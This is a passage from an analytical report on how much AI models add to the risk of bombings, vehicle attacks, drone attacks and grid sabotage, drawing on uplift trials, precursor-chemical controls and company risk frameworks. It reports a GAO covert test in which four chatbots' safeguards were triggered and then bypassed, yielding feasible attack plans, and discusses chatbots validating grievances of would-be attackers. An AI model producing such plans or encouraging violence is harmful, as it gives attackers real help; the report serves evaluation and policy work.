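### More bombings or a rare pandemic?

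The casualty record supports two opposite conclusions about where developers should direct their attention. The first is that they should focus on bombs, which have killed tens of thousands of people in terrorist attacks, while chemical and biological weapons have killed a few hundred at most. If a model made each kind of attack 10 per cent more common, nearly all the additional victims would die in bombings. Evidence about bombs is also plentiful, while estimates of engineered pandemics rest on judgement, and anyone can make pandemics the higher priority by assuming a large enough one.

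A contagious pathogen could kill millions because, unlike sarin or anthrax, it could keep spreading from person to person long after the attack. No terrorist has started a pandemic, but the absence of such an attack from 50 years of data does not show that it is impossible, or even that its yearly chance is below 1 per cent. If the chance had been 1 per cent every year, the probability of seeing none in 50 years would still have been 61 per cent.

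The two dangers can be compared by their expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. If terrorism kills 6,000 people a year, slightly more than in 2025, and AI raises that by 10 per cent, 600 more people die each year. If an engineered pandemic would kill 5 million people, AI would cause the same expected loss by raising the yearly chance of that pandemic by 0.012 percentage points (600 / 5,000,000), or about one additional pandemic every 8,300 years.

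All of these numbers are illustrative. The table changes one input at a time:

| Input changed | Added deaths a year | Added yearly chance of a pandemic with the same expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None (6,000 deaths, 10% rise, pandemic killing 5 million) | 600 | 0.012% |
| Baseline of 57 deaths, the West in 2025 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| Baseline of 19,000 deaths, close to GTTAC's count for 2024 | 1,900 | 0.038% |
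| Rise of 1% | 60 | 0.0012% |
| Rise of 50% | 3,000 | 0.06% |
| Pandemic killing 500,000 | 600 | 0.12% |
| Pandemic killing 50 million | 600 | 0.0012% |

The comparison depends most on the choice of baseline. If AI mostly helps lone attackers in the West, who have little training and no organisation, the baseline is dozens of deaths, and a tiny increase in the risk of a pandemic outweighs the additional bombings. If AI also helps armed groups in Pakistan or the Sahel, the baseline is in the thousands. The 6,000 also includes shootings and stabbings. If bombs and vehicles caused a third of the deaths, a 10 per cent rise in those deaths would mean 200 more, equivalent to a 0.004 percentage point increase in the risk of a pandemic.

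The heavy tail has the opposite effect. Attacks that kill at least 100 people cause about 40 per cent of deaths in the power-law model, so a year without any would understate the long-run average by up to two-fifths. Correcting for that could raise the baseline from 6,000 to 10,000 deaths and the matching chance from 0.012 to 0.02 percentage points. The size of the pandemic affects the comparison much more than rare, very large bombings do.

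Priorities also depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is without AI, so two people can agree about what a model can do and still disagree about which danger comes first. At a yearly chance of 0.12 per cent, or about one every 830 years, a pandemic would cause the same 6,000 expected deaths a year as terrorism, and a 10 per cent increase in either danger would do equal harm. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, AI would have to raise it by only about a hundredth of its present level to do more harm than a 10 per cent increase in terrorism would. AI would have to more than double the chance if it is 0.01 per cent.

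Bombings and pandemics could have the same expected deaths and still pose different dangers, because bombings happen often enough for police, shops that sell chemicals and AI developers to learn from each one, whereas a pandemic might kill millions before anyone could correct a mistake. This favours reserving the most drastic measures, such as halting development, for pathogen risks, but it does not weaken the case for less drastic precautions against bombs.

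Casualty records are also unlikely to show whether AI models are helping attackers. Between 2024 and 2025, deaths from terrorism fell by more than 2,000 for reasons with no obvious connection to AI. An increase of 600 would be hard to distinguish from changes of that size, and an additional pandemic every 8,300 years would take longer than recorded history to detect. If developers waited for this evidence, many avoidable deaths could occur without giving them an answer.

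## The case that AI adds little to vehicle attacks and bombings

Casualty records are unlikely to show whether AI models help attackers, so any estimate of their effect depends largely on what stops people who already want to attack. One common view is that they rarely lack information. A bomber needs the will to kill, the materials, enough practical skill to make a device work, and a way to avoid the police. Manuals circulated long before chatbots did, so on this view better instructions would help little.

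Better instructions would add few bombings if most plots fail for other reasons, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people set out to build a bomb. Of these, 80 per cent find adequate instructions, 30 per cent of that group obtain the materials, 20 per cent of those make a device that works, and half of the remainder strike before the police stop them. The result is 24 bombings. If a model gave all 1,000 people perfect instructions but did not help them past the other three obstacles, the total would rise only to 30. The argument fails, however, if a model also helps with those obstacles or strengthens people's will to attack.

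### Vehicle attacks and the decision to attack

*ProtectEU* (2026), the European Commission's counter-terrorism agenda for the EU, lists vehicle ramming among the "unsophisticated low-cost methods" that terrorists use. Most adults can drive, so they have almost nothing to learn from an AI model about this method. A model could suggest a date or an event, but organisers advertise public events and a search engine finds them just as well. The layout of a public space probably matters more than the attacker's knowledge, and the Commission wants planners to design protection into public spaces from the start.

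The possibility that AI encourages attackers is harder to dismiss. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, argued in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) that chatbots can speed up a person's path to violence by validating grievances and flattering existing beliefs. She added that there is not necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists. If chatbots do speed up that path, however, they affect intent, which the low-uplift argument treats as the main limit on vehicle attacks.

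Encouragement would also matter more for vehicle attacks than for bombings, because someone who decides on a vehicle attack faces few obstacles to attempting one. If chatbots led ten more people to that decision, most of them could make an attempt. Using the invented figures above, ten more people who decided to build bombs would produce an average of 0.25 bombings.

A capability threshold would do little about this danger, because encouraging someone takes little ability. A weak model that agrees with everything its user writes might do more harm than a strong one that objects. Developers can better address the danger by testing how their models respond to angry or despairing users and by monitoring conversations.

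### Written instructions and practical skill

In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) challenged the belief that terrorists could prepare for attacks online without training camps or practical experience. He distinguished techne, abstract technical knowledge that a manual can contain, from mētis, practical know-how that people gain through experience. Someone who has learned all the techne in a manual can still fail in practice because they lack mētis.

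Research on al-Qaeda's online training supports the same conclusion. In *The Internet* (2008), Stenersen found a vast amount of training literature on jihadist websites but few organised efforts to teach anyone with it. She described the internet as a "resource bank" that self-radicalised sympathisers largely ran for themselves. In *Bomb-Making for Beginners* (2013), she studied attempts to run online courses, which attracted a lot of interest but few active participants.

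Online material can still be useful to attackers. VOX-Pol's *Ideology Alone is Not Enough*, a history of terrorist training, describes much of it as technically imperfect but notes that the perpetrators of several high-profile attacks prepared partly online. Kenney and Stenersen were also writing about static documents and web forums, more than a decade before anyone could show a chatbot a photograph and ask what had gone wrong.

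The closest test of whether a model can supply practical skill comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of bench tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2 per cent of the group with models and 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as Kenney's distinction would lead one to expect, since a video shows how a practised person works.

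The trial does not rule out a modest effect. Nine people finished the core sequence, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Participants with AI models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and a pooled statistical analysis estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The laboratory was also fully stocked, so the trial measured skill but not the ability to obtain materials. The results may not apply to bomb-making, which differs from virology, or to the best current models, which are much better than those of summer 2025.

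### How often bombs fail and police intervene

It is plausible that homemade bombs often fail, but public figures support this only loosely. START found that most attacks without firearms killed nobody, but those attacks include arson and bombings meant only to damage property, as well as devices that failed. Clauset and colleagues used records that include only attacks that hurt somebody, so most failures are missing. Databases also rarely include people who gave up before they had a device.

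Police figures have a similar weakness. According to the European Commission, terrorism investigations in the EU led to more than 2,000 arrests and 1,800 convictions over five years. That is roughly 400 arrests a year, compared with 120 terrorist incidents in 2023 and 58 in 2024. But terrorist offences include spreading propaganda and raising money, so the ratio of arrests to incidents does not give the share of bomb plots that fail. Nobody can therefore replace the invented percentages above with measured ones.

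### Controls on precursor chemicals

If materials are a main obstacle, governments can raise or lower it through their controls on precursors, the ordinary chemicals used to make homemade explosives. According to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), the EU's current regulation, from 2019, aims to restrict the public's access to these chemicals and ensure that sellers report suspicious transactions. Countries choose how to restrict access. Of the 28 on the Commission's list, at least 17 have a ban, and eight issue licences for some or all of the restricted substances.

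In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required facilities that held certain dangerous chemicals to report them, follow a security plan and accept inspections. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but a motion to consider the bill failed in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

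The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, can no longer inspect sites or require them to follow their plans. CISA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, a notice still online in September 2025, offers voluntary help instead. The trade publication 3E reports that chemical industry associations, whose members had to comply with the rules, have been pushing to revive them.

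There is little direct evidence on how well such controls work. The European Commission lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019, all after the EU adopted an earlier precursor regulation in 2013. The earlier rules therefore did not stop determined attackers, but these cases do not show how many people the rules did stop. The Commission began a monitoring programme for the current regulation in 2020 and was still evaluating the law in November 2025. In its *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), it had already promised to propose a revision in 2026.

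Even a good evaluation might not isolate the effect, because bombings in Europe are rare and someone who cannot get chemicals may use a car or a knife. Studying the end of CFATS as a natural experiment would have the same problem. The program's end also mainly affected theft from facilities, whereas a lone bomber might try to buy materials in a shop.

The uncertainty means that AI developers who judge uplift to be low are relying partly on laws they do not control. A company that leaves explosives out of its framework because materials are hard to get should check whether that is still true wherever people use its model. It should also test whether the model helps people get around the controls on those materials, because its reasoning depends on those controls working.

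### A truck bombing under the marginal-risk method

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for deciding whether an open-weight model adds to a danger. The method also works for closed models. Its central question is how much risk a model adds beyond that from existing technology, such as web search. The paper applies the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as scams, disinformation and biological weapons, and finds six of the analyses incomplete. None of the seven dealt with bombs or vehicles. The table applies the method to the truck bombing from the discussion of OpenAI's criteria.

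| Step | Truck bombing planned with a chatbot |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | An untrained person, acting alone, relies on a model throughout the preparations |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Bombers have killed tens of thousands of people without AI, and manuals already circulate |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Chemical controls, police work and physical protection of public places |
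| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Little direct evidence; studies of other skills suggest a small or uncertain gain |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend against it | Developers can refuse requests and monitor users of closed models, but not of downloaded ones; governments can tighten chemical controls |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Whether a model can build practical skill, whether governments keep the controls, and how fast models improve |

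One developer has published a test that bears on the fourth step. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a medium-sized open-weight model, considers a moderately sophisticated attacker who wants to make a CBRNE weapon at home. With its refusals removed, the model produced realistic-looking recipes, but none contained enough information on its own for someone to assemble a weapon at home, and none added anything to what was already on the web. That fits the low-uplift argument, but the test only compared the model's recipes with existing material. It had no human participants who could ask the model for help when they got stuck, and frontier models are much more capable.

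Under this method, a model can add risk even when the crime is old. People used photo-editing software to fake sexual images of others long before generative AI, yet Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models considerable because non-experts could now do it easily. By the same reasoning, a model that removed the need for skill in bomb-making would also add risk. But a bomber has to handle materials, unlike someone faking an image, who can do all the work on a computer.

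Their other worked example shows how quickly a finding can go out of date. In early 2024 they found that open models that search software for vulnerabilities added little risk. By September 2026 OpenAI had announced that Astra, a closed model, had reached the company's top threshold for cyberattacks. The two findings concern different models, but anyone assessing vulnerability-finding now would have to start again from the first step. A finding of low uplift for explosives should likewise include a date and a schedule for repeating the test.

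Later work has also changed what new models are compared with. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing an open-weight model that year, compared the model's biological and cyber abilities with those of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models that people could already download. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that relying on such comparisons alone would allow the kind of risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum described. Open models make this creep worse because nobody can recall them after release.

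*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day cannot settle how much harm an open model will do, because users can keep modifying it. It also finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. For explosives, a developer would do best to compare a new model with both the web as it was before chatbots and the best model already available. The first comparison would show how much AI as a whole has changed a novice's chances, and the second would show what the new model adds.

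### What a coach adds to a manual

Adam Hadley, who directs the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information. He told DW that models change how quickly, easily and completely someone can find it, and that finding a manual is different from having "a bomb-making coach". A confused reader may give up or fail because a manual cannot answer questions or notice mistakes. A model that can do both might supply some of the practical knowledge that Kenney thought documents could not.

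Research on jihadist training gives this reply some support. *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms* finds that self-study is the most common way to learn online, and describes interaction with other jihadists as a potentially powerful learning tool that had not been fully exploited. One reason may be that it requires a skilled person who has time to spare and risks exposure by talking to strangers. A chatbot removes the need for that person, though the company that runs it may read the conversation. The interest in the online courses Stenersen describes suggests that would-be attackers would welcome the help.

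Hong and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much such coaching helps. Their participants used the models much like an instructor, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60 per cent uploaded images for the models to analyse. They succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than the internet group, but in another task the models often gave them wrong answers. Coaching by the models of 2025 therefore saved time on some work but did not clearly increase the number of people who could finish. The time saved could still matter, because the police have less opportunity to discover a shorter plot.

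The other reply concerns numbers. A gain too small to notice in one attacker could add up over many, and the invented example shows how the total depends on which obstacles a model affects:

| Case | Find instructions | Obtain materials | Make it work | Avoid the police | Bombings per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 24 |
| Perfect instructions | 100% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30 |
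| Perfect instructions, and coaching that doubles practical success | 100% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60 |
| The same, with controls that halve access to materials | 100% | 15% | 40% | 50% | 30 |
| Perfect instructions, but chats that help the police | 100% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 24 |

Coaching matters far more than instructions here, because it helps with a step where most people fail. The last row shows that a modest rise in detection could cancel the whole benefit of better instructions. That rise depends on a company or the police seeing the chats, which they can't do when someone runs a downloaded model at home.

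Past bombings that hurt anyone killed about five people on average. At that rate, perfect instructions would lead to about 30 more deaths for every 1,000 would-be bombers, and adding coaching would raise that to about 180. Causing 1,000 more deaths would take some 33,000 would-be bombers with instructions alone, or 5,600 with coaching as well. Far fewer than 33,000 people in the West are trying to build bombs. Insurgencies elsewhere involve far more people, but many of those groups already have experienced bomb-makers, so a model would probably add less. Small gains from AI could therefore lead to many deaths without approaching the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, unless coaching worked very well or drew in many new attackers.

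Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, doubts that either will happen. He told DW that AI might give attackers more information faster, but that an attack's success depends on many things. He expects more attacks to involve AI, but not many more attacks overall. His forecast is compatible with Hadley's worry. Only a trial could show how much a coach improves a novice's chances.

### The missing trial

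No public controlled trial appears to have measured whether AI helps people plan or carry out bombings or vehicle attacks. Anthropic's account of its uplift tests on explosives gives no results, and its drone study had no comparison group of people.

Researchers have run such trials for other dangers. Besides the laboratory study, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* did the same for hacking, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. It found mostly insignificant gains in completing whole attacks, and nearly all participants failed the harder attacks with or without AI.

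*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, is the closest template for a trial on explosives. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for CBRN scenarios. Some used only a search engine, some had an unreleased model from the start, and others began without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for new plans and for revised ones.

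Only the radiological plans met that standard. The specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level for 69 per cent of the sampled chemical plans, about the same share as for the radiological ones, yet the chemical plans showed no material uplift. This is good evidence for a central claim of the low-uplift argument, that excellent instructions need not make a novice much more dangerous. The radiological result suggests that the claim may not hold for every weapon. After Amazon added safeguards, the researchers tested the model again and it no longer crossed the thresholds.

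Gupta and colleagues set most of their scenarios at a minimum of 100 casualties. Many past truck bombings have exceeded that number, so explosives are severe enough to include in a similar study. The same design would suit them. It graded each stage separately, including how participants would acquire resources and avoid detection, so it could replace several of the invented percentages with expert estimates. But nobody in the study built anything, and if Kenney is right, well-informed novices will fail when they try to make a working device. A trial for explosives would therefore also need harmless practical tasks, like those METR recommends for other weapons.

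## What AI could change for drones and infrastructure sabotage

Kenney's point about practical skill fits manual work, such as building a bomb from chemicals, better than it fits drones and infrastructure sabotage. A drone attack has usually needed a trained pilot for every aircraft, but software can take over part of the pilot's job. A saboteur can wreck equipment with ordinary tools but seldom knows which damage will spread through a network. AI might make up for the lack of pilots or knowledge without the attacker learning a manual skill.

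### Drone casualties in Sudan and Ukraine

Between January and October 2026, drones killed more than 1,630 civilians in Sudan's civil war. That was nearly three-quarters of the civilian deaths that the UN Human Rights Office could confirm, according to a press release in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). In the first half of the year, the office documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities. It believes the true casualty figures are probably higher.

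Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). In July 2026 they killed 111 and wounded 710, the worst month of the war for short-range drone casualties, according to UN figures cited in Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). The toll fell to 68 killed and 380 injured in October, or 19 per cent of that month's civilian casualties, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Long-range weapons caused another 55 per cent, but the mission counts missiles and long-range drones together, so drones' total share is unknown.

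Even in July, short-range drones killed or wounded 821 civilians across a whole country at war, fewer than the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Forces with supply lines and trained crews caused these casualties over long campaigns. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what a few amateurs could do in a day, though they are good evidence that drones can kill many civilians over time.

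### The record of non-state groups

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, reports that Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul. In January 2018, Syrian rebels sent 13 crude drones carrying bombs against two Russian bases. Russia reported no injuries. The rebels claimed to have destroyed an expensive air-defence launcher, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation.

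A far deadlier attack followed in Syria in October 2023, when drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs. They killed at least 89 people by the health ministry's count, about as many as the truck attack in Nice. The government blamed insurgents, but no group claimed responsibility. Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary side in the civil war, now use drones on a much larger scale, but they have territory and an army's resources.

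The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* argues that extremist groups may adopt drones like those used in the Ukraine war because they are cheap, easy to adapt and low-risk for the operator. A group with a practised pilot can get all three advantages from an ordinary drone without AI, so the question for AI developers is what autonomy would add.

### What onboard autonomy does in current wars

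Most of the AI on drones in Ukraine handles one part of a flight at a time. It can work out a drone's position from camera images when satellite signals fail, recognise military equipment and steer the last stretch to the target, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). On small drones, a pilot typically chooses the target while the video link works, and the software keeps the drone on course if the link drops. The Kyiv Independent likened this to the focus tracking on a decent digital camera. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described the technology as "task-level autonomy" and said it had not reached the level of an independent "killer robot".

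Progress on machine-learning drones has been uneven. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both struggled to get them working at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned instead to drones that pilots control through fibre-optic cable, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In one video, a Russian drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris.

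By September 2026 Ukraine was using autonomy on a much larger scale. Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* that it had launched more than 10,000 Hornets at targets inside Russia in three months. The Hornet is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can circle before it dives at a target, and its optical system can detect, track and engage targets by itself. The number of launches does not show how often a person still decided what to attack.

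There is little public evidence that non-state groups use this kind of software, but its components are ordinary. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the AI-related parts investigators recovered from Russian drones were mostly commercial-grade electronics. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian firms developing autonomy software as a separate product for many types of drone. A group that bought or stole such a product would not need a chatbot's help.

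### Kallenborn's case for treating swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Kallenborn defines a drone swarm as several uncrewed machines that share an objective and adjust their behaviour by communicating with one another. If people coordinate the machines or program their movements in advance, he calls them "drones en masse". The 2018 attack in Syria used this simpler method. In May 2021, Israel became the first state to use a true swarm in combat, according to Kallenborn's *Swarming Drones*.

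In his 2020 study, he considers three ways to distinguish weapons of mass destruction from other weapons. The first is by the amount of harm they can cause. He argues that swarms qualify because an attacker can keep adding drones until the swarm passes any casualty threshold, and that 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles would pass almost all of them.

The second answer is moral. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons tend to kill civilians along with soldiers. If people choose a swarm's targets, the swarm is no worse in this respect than a long-range missile. But people could not supervise thousands of attacking drones, and in 2020 software could not reliably tell a soldier from a farmer. Kallenborn therefore counts only armed, fully autonomous swarms as indiscriminate.

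The third answer is how a weapon causes harm, such as by disease, poison or radiation. Swarms don't meet this criterion because they kill with bullets and explosions. Kallenborn still concludes that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction, though he considers them less lethal than the traditional kinds.

The argument from scale is too broad by itself, since 10,000 soldiers with rifles would also pass any threshold. The important difference is that a swarm would not need 10,000 people. Autonomy could remove one of the tightest limits on a three-person terrorist cell, which cannot recruit and train more pilots as an army can. The moral argument matters less for terrorism, because an attacker who wants to kill civilians does not need software that spares them.

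### Payload, cost, logistics and defences

Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind US policy on autonomous weapons, rejected the idea of terrorist drone swarms in December 2017. He was responding to *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists obtain tiny autonomous drones and mass killings follow around the world (CNAS, 2017). Scharre argued that the film relies on four assumptions, which he considered questionable at best: that governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences exist, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

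Events have weakened some of Scharre's objections. Armies now use small armed drones in huge numbers, and many of the parts are sold to the public. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) acknowledged that within months of his earlier article, several non-state groups had launched saturation attacks, which aim to overwhelm defences with numbers.

Kallenborn's point about defences has held up better. He cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, and even a simple net can stop some drones. Anti-drone nets now criss-cross Ukraine's front lines, according to The Star's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). But civilians in a crowd usually have no such protection, and autonomous drones depend less on the radio links that jammers disrupt. One expert in The Cipher Brief's *The Cat-and-Mouse Game of Preventing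 Drone Nightmares* expects neither attackers nor defenders to gain a lasting advantage.

A small group would find payload, cost and logistics harder to overcome. If one drone in five gets through and each of those kills or gravely injures two people, an attack with 2,000 victims would take 5,000 drones and, with one pilot for each, 5,000 pilots. Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian developer quoted by the Kyiv Independent, hopes that full autonomy will multiply his country's drone forces by 100. The same multiplier would cut the number of pilots to 50. But the group would still have to buy, arm, store and launch 5,000 drones without anyone noticing. It would also need explosives for all of them, so controls on precursor chemicals would hinder it as they hinder bombers.

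Larger drones could carry more, but they cost more and are easier targets for ordinary air defences. Kallenborn himself says that swarms need a strong industrial base to sustain them. For the next few years, autonomy seems more likely to let smaller groups carry out attacks on the scale of Homs than to let them kill thousands at once. That would be a serious change, but attacks on that scale would fall below the minimum severity in most company frameworks.

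### Where a general-purpose model might help with drones

A general-purpose model could contribute most by writing or adapting control software. The low-uplift argument is weaker for this task than for bombs, because code needs no controlled materials and its author can test and correct it in a simulator. Flying a real aircraft still takes practical skill, but a larger share of the work than with bombs is done on a computer, where models are strongest.

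In Anthropic's drone study, the best models mostly failed the hardest simulated tasks, but nobody appears to have run a public trial comparing how novices perform with and without a model. Such a trial would have to include the autonomy software already on the market, because a model that only reproduced that software would add little.

### Physical attacks on power and rail

On 3 January 2026, an arson attack on high-voltage cables cut power to about 45,000 households, or roughly 100,000 people, in southern Berlin. More than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes also lost power in the city's longest blackout since 1945, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). Five hospitals switched to back-up generators, and the attack disrupted trains and mobile networks (KRDO). Engineers completed a temporary repair on 7 January. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation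 (DW, 2026).

A far-left group called Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility for the attack and said it had meant to hit the fossil fuel industry, not to cause power cuts (RTÉ, 2026). The statement may be self-serving. If it is true, the attackers blacked out part of a capital city by accident, and causing a serious local outage takes less expertise than one might expect.

An attack on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, had a similar effect in December 2022, leaving about 45,000 customers without power for several days. Recent sabotage of European railways has mainly caused disruption. Arson on French high-speed lines just before the Paris Olympics in July 2024 affected about 800,000 passengers. An explosion damaged the line between Warsaw and Lublin in November 2025. Nobody died in either case, though a derailment in Poland could have killed many people.

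| Attack | Who lost service | Direct deaths | Deaths linked to lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore County, 2022 | About 45,000 customers | None | One, which the medical examiner ruled a homicide |
| French high-speed rail, 2024 | About 800,000 passengers | None | None reported |
| Warsaw–Lublin railway, 2025 | Passengers on one line | None | None reported |
| Berlin, 2026 | About 100,000 people | None reported | One possible |
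| Sudan's power and fuel supply, October–November 2026 | Millions of people | No separate figure | No count |

The outages in Moore County and Berlin stayed local. A far larger disaster would require damage that spreads, as when the loss of one part of a grid overloads others. Few saboteurs could predict how damage would spread, because that depends on how operators are running the network at the time and on information they keep private. A model that could predict it would let someone with the same tools do much more damage, so this ability would matter more than better instructions for using the tools.

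This is a plausible way for AI to give substantial uplift, but there is little public evidence for it. The AI model would need the relevant data, and a mistaken answer would leave the attacker with another local outage. Published evaluations of AI models have largely omitted physical sabotage, apart from the grid scenarios in a chatbot test by the US Government Accountability Office. A government laboratory could test the idea more safely than a company could, because the test needs a realistic model of a grid and a positive result might be dangerous to publish.

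### Deaths after the power fails

Investigators can usually count the people a bomb or drone kills, but deaths from a blackout are much harder to identify. An 83-year-old woman died during the Berlin outage, and the police did not explain the circumstances (KRDO), so it is unclear whether the blackout caused her death. In Moore County, the victim was an 87-year-old woman who relied on an oxygen machine, which made the connection to the blackout clearer.

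Death statistics would not have shown whether two or three people in Berlin died from cold or failed equipment. At Germany's usual death rate of about 12 per 1,000 people a year, roughly 13 of the 100,000 people affected would die in any four days, and chance alone often moves that number up or down by three or four.

Longer outages can kill many more people, but the estimates vary widely. After Hurricane Maria left much of Puerto Rico without power for months in 2017, the official death toll was 64 until the government adopted an estimate of 2,975. A household survey had suggested about 4,600. The storm also destroyed homes and blocked roads, so nobody can say how many of these people would have lived if the power had stayed on. Still, Maria suggests that deaths from lost services could reach OpenAI's threshold if an outage lasted for months, though no saboteur has caused such an outage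 in a rich country at peace.

The wars in Sudan and Ukraine offer larger examples, but the deaths are no better counted. Drone strikes that the UN attributed to the RSF hit electricity facilities and fuel stations in 11 Sudanese states 29 times in just over two weeks from 20 October 2026. The resulting blackouts interrupted dialysis, surgery and water supplies (allAfrica), but the UN gave no figure for the deaths that followed. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reported that intensified Russian missile and drone attacks that October led to rolling power cuts across the country. A casualty table that lists only people killed directly by weapons will understate the harm from such attacks by an unknown amount.

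### The same blackout under different rules

Suppose a city loses power for a month. The four company frameworks treat the model's part in the attack differently depending on how the attacker cut the supply:

| Method | Coverage in the four frameworks |
|---|---|
| Malware written with a model's help | Cyber thresholds at OpenAI, Google and Meta; none at Anthropic |
| Physical damage by a person whom a chatbot advised | No threshold |
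| Drones flown by people whom a chatbot advised | No threshold |
| Drones directed by a general-purpose model | An emerging risk at Meta, without a threshold; nothing at the others |

The residents would be equally cold in every case. California's and New York's laws do little to close the gap, because their provisions on autonomous conduct apply to a physical attack only when a model acts with almost no human involvement.

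The main argument for treating physical sabotage differently from hacking is that saboteurs have to visit each site. The attackers in Berlin did, but in Sudan the Rapid Support Forces used drones to hit power and fuel sites across 11 states without sending anyone to them. They needed an army's resources to do it. If autonomy reduces the number of people such a campaign requires, drones will be the first physical method to which the argument no longer applies.

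Knowing which failures spread would help a hacker as much as an arsonist or a drone pilot. Testing only whether a model can break into a control system doesn't show whether it can choose the system whose loss would do the most harm. A developer could test this on a simulated network as part of its existing cyber evaluations, and could apply the result to physical attacks as well. Any resulting safeguards would need exceptions for grid engineers, who do the same analysis to prevent blackouts.

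## Tests of whether chatbots help plan attacks

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates matters for Congress, covertly tested chatbots in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI. After talking to experts, its staff chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the power grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned each of the four most-used AI platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to one scenario. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, reports that each platform produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours.

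| | Bombing scenario | Power grid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms tested | Two | Two |
| Intended harm | Mass casualties | Economic harm |
| Method in the plans | A bomb in a vehicle (both) | A drone (one); firearms (one) |
| Timing in the plans | An exact date and time (both) | A season of the year (one) |
| Safeguards | Triggered, then bypassed (both) | Triggered, then bypassed (both) |
| Enough information to plan and carry out an attack, in GAO's judgement | Yes (both) | Yes (both) |

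Only half of these results concern mass killing. A blackout can kill people who depend on electrical medical equipment, as in Moore County, but a grid attack could cause the economic harm in GAO's scenario without killing anyone.

### How GAO judged the plans feasible

GAO's investigators worked with experts to decide which parts of each plan they could check safely. They then did research, carried out surveillance and interviewed specialists. One specialist was a bomb squad commander from a fire department in a major metropolitan area, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). These checks did not require building a device, so "feasible" means informed people thought the plan could work.

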